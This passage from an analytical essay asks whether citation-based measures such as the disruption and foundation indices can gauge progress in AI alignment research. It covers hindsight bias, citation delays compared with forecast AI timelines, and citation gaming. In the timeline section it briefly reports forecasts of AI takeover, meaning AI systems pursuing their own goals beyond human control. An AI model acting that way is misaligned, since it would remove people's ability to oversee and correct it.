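| Wu, Wang and Evans | 877 | Papers from the same journals and years | Mean in the top 2% |
| Wei and colleagues (2020) | 557 | Random papers from the same journal issues | No difference (0.236 and 0.239) |
| Wei and colleagues (2023) | 164 | Papers from the same journals and years | Prize papers 0.07 higher |
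| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 268, including Lasker Awards | Papers of the same year with similar citations and team size | No significant link |
| Kim and colleagues | 302 | Other papers, adjusting for citations | No significant link |
| Fang and Evans | 309 | Papers from the same journals and years | Mean near the top 7%, median near the middle |

Kim and colleagues also tested 278 papers that the American Physical Society had selected as milestones, and again found no significant link with the disruption index. Citation counts were strongly linked to both the milestone papers and the Nobel papers. A paper with somewhat more than twice as many citations as another (one unit on a logarithmic scale) had 5.6 times the odds of being a Nobel paper.

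Kim and colleagues' own measure also did well. They train a model on the citation graph to give each paper two embeddings, one for the earlier work it builds on and one for the later work that builds on it. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two, so it is high when later research has moved away from the paper's sources. A rise of ten percentile points in this score multiplied the odds of being a Nobel paper by 1.34.

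Many Nobel papers in Kim and colleagues' data have very high disruption scores and some have very low ones, even though the regression shows no significant link. The regression tests whether the index adds information beyond citations and the new measure, and it apparently adds little.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the citation window. Wu, Wang and Evans used the longest window their data allowed, according to Lin and colleagues, who include Wu. When Fang and Evans counted all citations up to 2025, the mean for Nobel papers rose from 0.02 to 0.167, which is in the top 2.3% and close to the original result. Shorter windows are less reliable for ordinary papers too. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) found that scores after three years correlated with final scores at less than 0.8 in every field it examined.

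A long window gives older papers more time to collect citations, so Fang and Evans also ranked each Nobel paper only against papers from the same year and journal. The average Nobel paper ranked above 52.4% of these papers with a five-year window and 73.7% with all citations. These averages are in effect AUCs of 0.52 and 0.74. The five-year result is barely better than guessing, and the respectable all-citations result requires at least 15 years of citations.

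The comparison group also matters. Nobel papers have many citations, and Wang and colleagues compared each one with papers that had nearly as many, which removes any advantage the index gets from citation counts. Kim and colleagues checked for such an advantage by shuffling the citation graph, much as Holst and colleagues had done. The Nobel papers were even more concentrated in the top 10% for disruption in the shuffled graph than in the real one. If a paper has 5,000 citations and its references have few, most papers that cite it in a shuffled graph will not also cite its references, so it looks disruptive whatever its content.

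Old papers add further noise. In the 2020 test by Wei and colleagues, both Nobel papers and their neighbours averaged about 0.24, which is very high. Missing references probably inflated both averages, since the sample went back to 1900. Nobel papers in medicine also tend to score as more consolidating than those in physics, so samples with different mixes of fields can give different results.

The very low scores of some landmark papers often have a simpler cause, which is that more than one paper reported the discovery. Suppose two teams make the same discovery, the second paper cites the first, and everyone who uses the discovery cites both. Every later paper then cites the second paper together with one of its references, so the second paper's score can fall from 1 to −1 because of a single citation. Kim and colleagues looked at the ten landmark papers on which the disruption index and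 their own measure disagreed most, and all ten involved simultaneous discoveries or one discovery split between papers. Alignment researchers who publish a result in two linked papers would have the same problem.

Tests on milestone physics papers have not settled whether disruption scores can identify breakthroughs. Leibel and Bornmann describe two such tests. In the first, 39 milestone papers from one physics journal scored 0.15 higher than matched papers. In the second, which used 21 milestone papers from another journal, the difference was 0.03 and not significant. In a third test, by Deng and Zeng, milestone papers had an average disruption percentile of 64, but review articles, which summarise existing work, had 65. Ignoring the 3% of references with the most citations raised the milestone papers' average to 93. However, Deng and Zeng chose 3% because it worked best on these same papers,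 so the improved index still needs to be tested on new ones.

### The foundation index

Fang and Evans think the disruption index doesn't distinguish between two reasons for citing a paper without also citing its references. Later authors may see the paper as a new starting point, or they may just be using it as a tool. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer cites an earlier one on layer normalization, a technique for stabilising training, because the transformer uses it. Explaining the transformer didn't require discussing the work that came before layer normalization, so omitting that work doesn't show that layer normalization displaced it. In Fang and Evans's data, 74% of the citations counted as disruptive come from papers that cite neither the original paper's references nor any of its follow-ups, a pattern typical of tools and review articles.

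Their alternative, the foundation index, looks at the follow-ups. For each paper that cites the focal paper, an analyst counts how many of the focal paper's other citing papers it also cites, and how many of the focal paper's references. If it cites more follow-ups, the citation is foundational. If it cites more references, the citation is extensional, and if it cites neither, the citation is generalizing. A tie counts as half foundational and half extensional. The foundation index is the foundational share of all citations:

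F = foundational citations / all citations

Suppose ten papers cite an alignment paper. Four of them cite more of its follow-ups than its references, three do the opposite, one cites equal numbers of both, and two cite neither. F is then 4.5/10, or 0.45.

The foundation index did much better on Nobel papers, ranking them above about 84–85% of papers from the same year and journal. It also does better on some landmark papers that the disruption index badly misranks. The paper reporting the first observation of gravitational waves from colliding neutron stars is in the bottom 1% for disruption, because 39% of the papers that cite it also cite the earlier observation of colliding black holes. A famous predecessor doesn't lower a paper's score on the foundation index, as long as later authors mostly cite the paper alongside newer work.

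Fang and Evans also found evidence against one of the original arguments for the disruption index. Wu, Wang and Evans had reported that review articles score lower than the papers they review, as expected if reviews consolidate existing work. Fang and Evans reproduced this result, with means of −0.001 for reviews and 0.018 for the reviewed papers. But when they removed records with no references, which made up less than 2.5% of each group, the means became −0.006 for reviews and −0.007 for the reviewed papers. That difference is tiny, but reviews also scored higher than the reviewed papers in most of their other checks.

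The foundation index has not been independently tested. Fang and Evans developed it by examining citation networks and did not register their analysis in advance. Its scores rise with citations, presumably because a well-cited paper has more follow-ups for others to cite. Citation counts explain only part of its success, since the index still predicted Nobel Prizes when Fang and Evans held citations constant. A database that omits forum posts would also distort the index. If a paper cites an alignment result and three follow-ups posted on a forum, the database would miss the follow-ups and record a generalizing citation.

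More importantly for alignment, a paper can be the foundation of a large literature that is wrong. If researchers spent ten years refining a method that fails on systems more capable than people, the paper that introduced it would have a high foundation index throughout.

### Asking experts for examples

The most favourable result for the disruption index comes from a survey by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), who asked scientists at ten research institutions to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had consolidated them. Lin and colleagues reanalysed the 190 responses from 20 scholars. The papers named as disruptive had an average index score of 0.21, in the top 1%, and those named as consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. The index distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.83.

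This AUC measures how well the index separates the two groups of nominated papers. Both groups are extreme, so separating them is easier than picking breakthroughs out of an ordinary year's research. The survey also gave respondents definitions and example papers of each type before they answered. The examples may have clarified the question, but they may also have steered respondents towards the kinds of papers that the index already ranked well. Nominations from 20 people are useful evidence that the index matches some experts' idea of disruption, but they are a weak basis for evaluating a whole field.

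Lin and colleagues also list nine papers that *Nature*'s editors picked as extraordinary for the journal's 150th anniversary. All nine have positive scores, from 0.08 to 0.96. Lin and colleagues do not compare them with other *Nature* papers of the same age and fame, so it is unclear how surprising the positive scores are.

### Hindsight bias

All of these tests rely on people who already know which research came to be seen as a breakthrough. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how much knowing an outcome can affect judgement. He gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the result and told others that one of the four had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory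 a probability of about a third, while those told that the British had won put it above half.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability, so they could not simply set the knowledge aside. He and Ruth Beyth also asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember being more confident than they had been about events they believed had happened.

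An expert who names a breakthrough decades later is in the same position as the students who knew the outcome. To the expert, the paper's importance seems to have been visible from the start, and its rivals seem less plausible than they were. The expert may still be right about the paper, but a match between the index and the expert's choice is only weak evidence that anyone could have used the index to spot the paper early.

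The breakthrough labels can also depend on the citation counts they are used to test. Leibel and Bornmann warn that experts can see these counts when they choose milestones. In an extreme case, if a committee considered only the 100 most-cited papers out of 10,000 and drew the winners by lot, every winner would be in the top 1% for citations, and citations would appear to identify breakthroughs very well. Real committees read the papers, but citations still influence which ones they hear about. This makes the strong results for citations in nearly all of these tests hard to interpret.

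Lists of breakthroughs leave out promising work that failed. Suppose 10 breakthroughs and 90 celebrated failures all have the same very high score, and 100,000 ordinary papers score lower. The AUC is above 0.999, because the failures are a tiny part of the comparison group. Yet someone who picked one of these 100 top-scoring papers at random would have only a 10% chance of finding a breakthrough. A funder deciding which new alignment agenda to support needs to know how well the measure separates breakthroughs from celebrated failures.

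Experts also choose milestones from a history shaped by the winning paradigm. Kuhn argued that science textbooks mainly mention earlier work that contributed to current theories, which makes the past look like steady progress towards the present. A list of milestones may therefore omit a paper that addressed a good question within an abandoned framework, even if it was the best work of its time.

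### What late labels get right

Late judgements use better evidence, because by the time a committee honours a discovery, other scientists have usually repeated the experiments and built on the result. Early judgements can be badly wrong. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for reporting that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, but later researchers found that it did not. Evaluators can also mark down very novel work, as they did with grant proposals, so asking experts on the day of publication would not produce reliable labels either.

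Late labels are therefore the better guide to which papers turned out to be important. But combining them with late citations does not test early detection. A fair test would combine labels assigned after the evidence came in with index values from before it did.

Even with that change, Nobel Prizes could test only how well an index ranks papers, because committees award them nearly every year, regardless of how much physics has advanced that decade.

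### Labels for an unsolved problem

Citation-based measures can't be tested against prizes for solving alignment, because nobody has solved it. Researchers could instead use best-paper awards, adoption by AI companies, surveys of experts or the reviews that some forums hold of older posts. All of these record what people currently find valuable. Those judgements may be right, but recognition given long after publication is usually trustworthy because the work has had a long record of success on the real problem. No such record exists yet for systems more capable than their overseers.

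The result of such a test could change if today's leading approach failed. Suppose experts label 20 alignment papers as breakthroughs. Twelve of them develop the leading approach, and each outranks 90% of ordinary alignment papers on some index. The other eight each outrank only 50%. The AUC is (12 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5)/20, or 0.74, so the index seems useful.

A few years later, the approach turns out not to work on more capable models. Experts remove the 12 papers from the list and add four that had warned of the failure, each of which outranks 30% of ordinary papers. Although the index and the citations are unchanged, the AUC is now about (8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3)/12, or 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

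In practice, experts would probably not remove all 12, because a method can fail on future systems and still have made current ones more reliable. This is a reason to label specific results, such as "this method reduced reward hacking in 2026 models", which can remain true after the field changes direction. Whether a paper was a breakthrough in alignment depends on what solving alignment turns out to require.

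### A fairer test

Metascientists could avoid most of these problems by setting up the test before anyone knows the outcome:

1. They list every alignment paper and substantial forum post from one year, using a fixed rule, and never remove any of them. Work that its authors later abandon stays on the list.
2. They save a copy of the citation data at publication and again after one, two and five years, and compute from each copy the indices that are available by then.
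3. At publication, experts give probabilities for specific outcomes, such as whether an independent team will confirm the result on a newer model within five years.
4. After the five years, other experts judge what each work contributed. They see the work and the later experiments that bear on it, but no citation counts, index values or earlier predictions.
5. The researchers then compare the judgements with the saved index values and with the original predictions.

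The last step would show whether an index is worth having. If experts predict just as well without it, the index adds nothing, even if its AUC is respectable. If combining the index with experts' predictions works better than either alone, funders would have a reason to look at both.

Even with citation counts hidden, most alignment researchers would recognise the best-known papers and have a rough idea of how often others cite them. The organisers could ask judges which papers they recognised, then check whether the results hold for the rest. They could also recruit some judges from neighbouring fields, who would know less about a paper's reputation but might be worse at assessing its content.

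Breakthroughs are rare, so the test would have to be large. If judges regarded 25 works out of 500 as major contributions and an index had an AUC of 0.70, the margin of error would be about 0.12 either way. The true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58, which is little better than guessing, to 0.82. Combining data from several years would narrow this range but would take longer.

To test whether an index can track the whole field, the judges would also have to compare years. They could read random samples of work from different years and assess how much each sample added to what researchers could already do. An index that follows progress should be higher for the years the judges rate as more productive. A decade would give only ten data points, so the organisers would need to include other fields.

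Older lists could shorten the wait for the ranking test. Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database, for example, contains citation counts from before anyone could know which items would matter most today. Judges could now assess the same items without seeing those counts. However, nobody recorded expert predictions for the items in 2020, and asking experts now what they would have predicted then would risk the error that Fischhoff found.

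## Citation delay and the deadline for solving alignment

A five-year test would be reasonable in most sciences, which have no deadline. If astronomers take 40 years instead of 20 to explain dark matter, they learn the answer later and lose little else. Alignment researchers, however, need to solve enough of their problem before companies build systems that would be dangerous if misaligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues, in an essay on automating alignment research, that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, which people might have to do very fast. He thinks they could run out of time even with help from AI systems as good at alignment research as the top human experts.

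### Two fields with the same citations

A field finishes in time if:

work remaining / average pace of work < time remaining

A cumulative count of papers or citations measures, at best, the work already done. Suppose two hypothetical fields each complete 20 units of useful work in their first year, 30 in their second and 45 in their third. Every unit attracts 50 citations, so the fields have identical citation records of 1,000 in the first year, 1,500 in the second and 2,250 in the third. The first field needs 90 units to solve its problem and the second needs 300. If dangerous systems arrive at the end of the third year, the first field has just finished, while the second is 32% done and would need more than two further years at the same rate of growth.

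This example makes the favorable assumption that citations are exactly proportional to useful work. Even so, an analyst would need to know the 90 and the 300, and nobody can provide such numbers for alignment while the criteria for a solution are unknown.

### How long recognition takes

Machine learning researchers mostly cite recent work. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works those papers cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) puts the average age of a cited work at 9.6 years in machine learning, compared with 14.9 in history. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the average age of references in AI preprints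 fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022.

Young reference lists are weak evidence that AI researchers recognise good work quickly, because any growing field has them. If a literature grows by 20% a year, about 60% of all earlier papers are from the last five years. Researchers who picked their references at random would therefore give those papers about 60% of their citations, close to the figure that Singh and colleagues found, even if no paper ever went out of date or won quick recognition. Nguyen and Eger likewise attribute the falling age of cited papers to how quickly AI researchers produce new work.

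Some papers go unrecognized for decades, and metascientists call them "sleeping beauties". Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Such cases don't show how common long delays are, and nobody can list the important papers that have yet to be recognized.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, whose novelty score counts first-time pairs of journals, provide better evidence in *Bias against novelty in science*. According to their summary for VoxEU, they tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and a big hit if its citations were in the top 1% for its field and year. After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being big hits than comparable papers with no new pairs. However, they were less likely to be big hits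 in citation windows shorter than three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers were at a disadvantage in windows shorter than five years, and had a clear advantage only in windows of at least nine years.

A funder who judged these papers after two years would have undervalued the group with the best prospects. The delay may be shorter in alignment, where authors post preprints and can cite each other within months. The finding also relies on a novelty score based on unusual pairs of journals, which matched experts' novelty tags poorly in the test on biomedical papers. The novel papers' advantage came entirely from citations in other fields. If the same is true in alignment, an analyst who counts only citations from other alignment papers could miss much of the recognition that novel work eventually gets.

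### When a measure arrives in time

Citations can help people decide what to do about a new line of research only if:

citation window + indexing lag + time to redirect work < time left

The indexing lag, which is the time a database takes to record the citing papers, might plausibly be six months. Redirecting work might take a year, including the time to change grants, hire people and let them produce something useful.

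In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them (Wells (2026), *Driverless*). A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).

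Under these assumptions, a measure with a five-year window, such as the five-year disruption score, would take about 6.5 years to affect new work, more than twice Christiano's three years. Even if indexing and redirecting work took no time, the measure would be two years too late. The longest window that fits within three years is 1.5 years, and Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are at a disadvantage when windows are that short.

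Analysts can so far compute five-year scores only for papers from 2021 and earlier, which excludes the 2022 paper that made RLHF famous. The scores are of limited use for current decisions because so much of the field is newer. More than 40% of the safety papers in the public conference tracker are from 2026, and none of those will have a complete five-year score until 2031.

Other forecasters give very different amounts of time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a strong professional in every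 mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median forecast among the experts it surveyed was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

| Forecast | Time left | Longest usable citation window |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | About 1 year | None |
| High risk of takeover within three years (Christiano) | Up to 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25% chance of AGI by 2039 (Forecasting Research Institute) | About 12 years | About 10.5 years |
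| 50% chance of AGI by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | About 23 years | About 21.5 years |

These events differ, and an AI system could be dangerous before it met the survey's definition of AGI. But if the experts' median is right, there is plenty of time for a five-year citation window, and even for the nine years that moderately novel papers need. The objections to citation measures would then concern what they measure rather than how long they take.

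Forecasters' recent record gives reason to distrust the longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that experts had underestimated its speed. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, did worse than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

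A funder can plan for more than one possible deadline. For example, it might see a 40% chance of dangerous systems within three years and a 60% chance that they are more than ten years away. A measure that takes 6.5 years would be useless in the first case but would arrive in time in the second. Citation data are cheap enough that collecting them might still be worthwhile, though the funder couldn't rely on them for decisions about the next three years.

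The deadline also depends partly on what companies do. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Good evidence that alignment was far behind would be another reason to slow down, but it would have to arrive early enough for companies or governments to act on it.

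### How much models change in a year

While citations accumulate, the AI systems that alignment researchers study keep changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this length at about 3.6 months. Over one year that means:

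2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Suppose researchers publish a paper showing that a method finds hidden flaws in models that can complete three-hour tasks. By the time the paper has a full year of citations, the best models will be able to complete 30-hour tasks. The method may still work on them, but authors who cite the paper for its original result provide no evidence about whether it does.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend in several ways, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% error in either direction would put one year's growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The task lengths were much less certain.

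It is harder to say what a tenfold increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models do far worse on real work. He finds that task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal figures from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, alignment researchers may have more time than METR's trend suggests, and a year-old result may be less out of date. Even much slower growth would be a problem for a five-year window, though, because task length would still grow 32-fold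 if it doubled every year.

### Faster signals and what they lose

Analysts could shorten the wait by counting citations earlier, but early counts are noisy. Suppose one paper averages six citations every three months and another averages four. If citations arrive independently and at random, the first paper is ahead only about two-thirds of the time after three months, and about 97% of the time after 30 months. Real citations come in clusters, for instance when one research group cites the same work in several papers, so early rankings are probably even less reliable than this.

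Averaging over thousands of papers would remove most of this noise from a measure of the whole field, but not the bias against novel papers in short citation windows or the inflation of citation counts as the field grows.

Using an early signal to predict citations adds a second source of error, because citations are themselves an imperfect measure of quality. Among accepted machine learning papers, citations correlated with reviewers' scores at only 0.19. If an early signal correlated with eventual citations at 0.8 and carried no other information about quality, its correlation with reviewers' scores would be 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. An early signal could do better if it reflected aspects of quality that later citations miss, but someone would have to show that it did.

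Download counts are available within days of publication, but people download a paper before they know whether it is any good, so the counts depend heavily on its title, authors and publicity. AI agents that gather papers for their users may also download many that no person reads. Forum votes are slightly better, since most voters have presumably read at least some of the post, but they still measure immediate approval.

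A third option is to predict citations. An analyst trains a model on older papers, using features such as the abstract, authors, venue and early citations, to estimate how many citations a new paper will have in five years. The analyst can then assess a new paper without waiting for the citation window to pass, but the training papers must be at least five years old. A model trained in late 2026 could learn only from papers published by 2021, when the field was much smaller. In 2019 the three conferences in the public tracker accepted only nine safety papers. The model would have little basis for predicting which topics and authors will matter now, and nobody could fully check its predictions for 2026 papers until 2031.

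Predicted citations also leave out the most useful information that citations might contain, which is whether a method worked when other researchers tried it. Researchers who find that a method works may keep using and citing it, so later citation counts can reflect how it fared. A prediction made on the day of publication is based only on how often similar-looking papers were later cited, so two papers that look alike would get the same prediction even if one method failed the following year and the other succeeded.

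### Estimating the work that remains

A few people have tried to estimate directly when alignment will be solved or how much of the work is done. In summer 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their expectations on a whiteboard. Most had a view on when AGI would arrive, but very few had considered when alignment would be solved. The few who gave a date suggested about 2037.

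The organisers turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. They compared it with a public forecast for an early form of AGI and calculated a 59% chance that alignment would be solved first. They meant this as an illustration, and invited readers to add their own estimates in a survey. So little information went into the curve that it gives a probability of about 7% that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting took place. The calculation also treats the two dates as unrelated, although better AI could speed up alignment research, and a commenter objected to this.

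In early 2026, an alignment researcher made a more detailed attempt, comparing the effort spent on AI safety with the effort behind earlier engineering projects and taking most of the estimates from language models. By these estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the Apollo Moon programme and the rocketry that led to it took about 3.5 million. AI safety had used between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of 10,000. The researcher then surveyed recent advances and guessed that the field was about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI systems might take over. If the field kept growing at about 20% a year, those figures would reach roughly 25% and 50% after five more years.

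The comparison with earlier projects does little to support the 10–20% estimate. If alignment takes as much work as steam engine safety, 10,000 person-years are between a third and two-thirds of the total. If it takes as much work as Apollo, they are about 0.3%. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, person-years may not measure progress at all. The researcher chose between these possibilities by judging how solved the problem looks today, and admitted that the final figure was a gut feeling.

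According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution. The chance that at least one approach works depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. If five approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 92%. If they all rested on the same assumption, that chance could be as low as 40%.

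## What happens when citations are rewarded

When jobs and grants depend on citations, researchers care about being cited. Citation measures then have a problem besides delays and missing records, described by Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. A central bank may find that some statistic reliably moves with inflation, but once it tries to control inflation through that statistic, banks and borrowers change their behaviour and the relationship no longer holds.

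If a rise in citations is 90% likely in an advancing field and 30% likely in a stuck one, an observer who starts from even odds and sees a rise becomes 75% confident that the field is advancing. If researchers in a stuck field start working to get cited, and this raises the 30% to 80%, the observer becomes only 53% confident. A constant amount of gaming would distort the trend less because it would inflate every year's citations alike, so the trend is least reliable just after someone introduces the reward.

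### Ways to get cited

Researchers can get more citations without dishonesty by working on popular topics and avoiding unusual projects, so this effect of rewarding citations is hard to detect. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, list avoiding risky topics among the known effects of research metrics, but say that until recently the evidence for such effects was mainly anecdotal.

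Researchers can also split one study into several papers. If a study is published as one paper and 12 later papers cite it, its author gets 12 citations and an h-index of 1. If the author publishes it as three papers and all 12 later papers cite each one, the author gets 36 citations and an h-index of 3 for the same work. 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv named these "salami papers" among its reasons for limiting submissions in October 2026.

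Self-citation is even easier, but evaluators can spot it and subtract it. A citation ring raises citation counts without self-citation. If ten researchers each write three papers a year, and every paper cites one work by each of the other nine, each researcher gains 27 citations a year.

Some people buy citations. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) reports that researchers posing as a fictional author bought 50, and Richardson (2025) found an advertisement offering 100 for $300. An inflated count doesn't prove that the person cited arranged it, though. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that cited a real researcher, who denied any fraud and suspected an impersonator. Nobody seems to have reported citation rings or bought citations in alignment research.

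### Italy after 2010

The best-known early evidence that rewards change how researchers publish is Linda Butler's 2003 finding that Australian academics published more, mostly in less-cited journals, after their universities' funding came to depend on publication counts. Other researchers have disputed the finding.

Italy provides stronger evidence. After a 2010 law, scientists and engineers seeking a university post had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The evaluation agency initially set each threshold at the median for people already in the rank they sought, and counted self-citations.

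Baccini and colleagues measured each country's "inwardness", the percentage of its citations that come from papers with an author in the same country. This captures both self-citations and citation rings among researchers in the same country. They compared Italy with ten other countries that produce a lot of research.

| Rise in inwardness | Italy | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
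| 2008–2016 | 8.3 points | 3.6 points |

In the second period, Italy had the largest rise in inwardness in 23 of 27 fields. The rise seems to begin slightly before the new rules because inwardness is dated by the year the cited paper was published, and after 2011 Italians were citing work they had already published.

Baccini and colleagues argue that gaming explains Italy's rise in inwardness by eliminating other explanations. International collaboration raises inwardness automatically, but collaboration did not grow unusually fast in Italy. Italian researchers might instead have narrowed their topics. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but they think it unlikely that researchers in so many fields did so at once, only in Italy, just as the rules changed. They also cite a study in which self-citation rose among the scientists who needed to pass the thresholds, which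 is hard to explain except as gaming.

The effect on the national total was modest. If Italy had followed the other countries after 2008, its inwardness in 2016 would have been about 26% instead of 30.7%. Enough extra domestic citations to raise Italy's total by about 7% could account for that gap. In a field growing as fast as alignment, hiring alone can change citation counts by far more than 7%. Gaming is a bigger problem when comparing individuals, because some people do a lot of it and others do none.

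### Machine-written papers and invented references

Language models make it easier to produce papers and fill their reference lists. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv after their abstracts first showed signs of language model use. This estimate may be too high, because the study dates adoption from the first abstract that a detector flags, and a detector is more likely to flag something in a month when an author posts many papers. According to Contaldi (2026), critics found that the same dating rule produces an apparent effect even with placebo data.

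Contaldi counted arXiv submissions instead of using detectors. Since December 2025, shortly after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods, submissions outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics submissions doubled in a year, and about two-thirds of that increase came from more authors submitting, not from a few prolific ones. ArXiv's AI categories show no such break, but the main one was already growing by 47% a year. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that authors can now submit only two papers a month, after arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier.

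These figures don't show that authors are chasing rewards, since a useful tool would raise output anyway. Either way, the effect on citation counts is much the same, because twice as many papers contain roughly twice as many references.

Some of those references are to works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to match 111 million references to real works. Some references have always failed to match, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the study counted only the excess over the rate before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv. Across four collections of papers, the excess implied about 147,000 invented citations in 2025. Journals caught few of them. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the invented citations were still in the published versions.

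*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference where alignment researchers publish, had at least two references that probably did not exist or listed substantially wrong authors.

An invented reference does little direct harm to citation counts, because there is usually no real paper to receive the credit. It matters more when authors cite real papers that a language model suggested and they never read. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references also favoured prominent authors in their genuine references. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who used language models cited slightly less-cited work than before. Both could be right, since the first result concerns careless authors and the second covers users in general, with data ending in June 2024. If more authors cited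 suggested papers without reading them, the best-known alignment papers would gain citations.

### What MATS's figures show

Alignment organisations already advertise citation counts. MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, reported over 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an organisational h-index of 37 when it recruited fellows for summer 2026. It also said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. By December 2026, MATS reported on its website over 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, and said that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security.

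Citations rose by about 130% between the two reports, and publications by about 43%. New papers probably account for little of the difference. In MATS's internal analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, fellows from cohort 5.0 averaged 42 citations and those from cohort 9.0 averaged 2. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from older papers in an expanding field, and much of it would have happened even if MATS had stopped training people in January.

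The figures are good evidence that MATS fellows produce research that others notice, but they cannot show how much of this research exists because of MATS. The programme had roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. In two recent cohorts, reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the strongest single predictor of whether the applicant published afterwards. Many of these people would have published anyway. Fellows also work with mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so more than one organisation can count the same paper as its own.

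In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence, because only 46% of alumni responded and "possibly" is a noncommittal answer. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. MATS links its citation count to a Google Scholar profile, where forum posts do not collect citations, so the total may leave out much of what fellows produce.

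Comparing the lowest-ranked applicants MATS admitted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected would give a better estimate of its effect on publishing, since the two groups should be similar. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second publish an alignment paper within two years, the effect is about 15 percentage points, although MATS could truthfully advertise a 60% publication rate. Few applicants in any one cohort are close to the cutoff, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts.

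### The pull on alignment research

Rewarding citations could draw alignment researchers towards conferences and popular topics and away from replication, negative results and theory posted on forums, though the evidence for this is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Alignment organisations advertise citations and assess publication records | Documented for MATS |
| Researchers change how they cite when careers depend on it | Good evidence from Italy, none from alignment |
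| Alignment research has shifted towards conferences | Probable, from publication data |
| Citation rewards helped to cause this shift | Conjecture |
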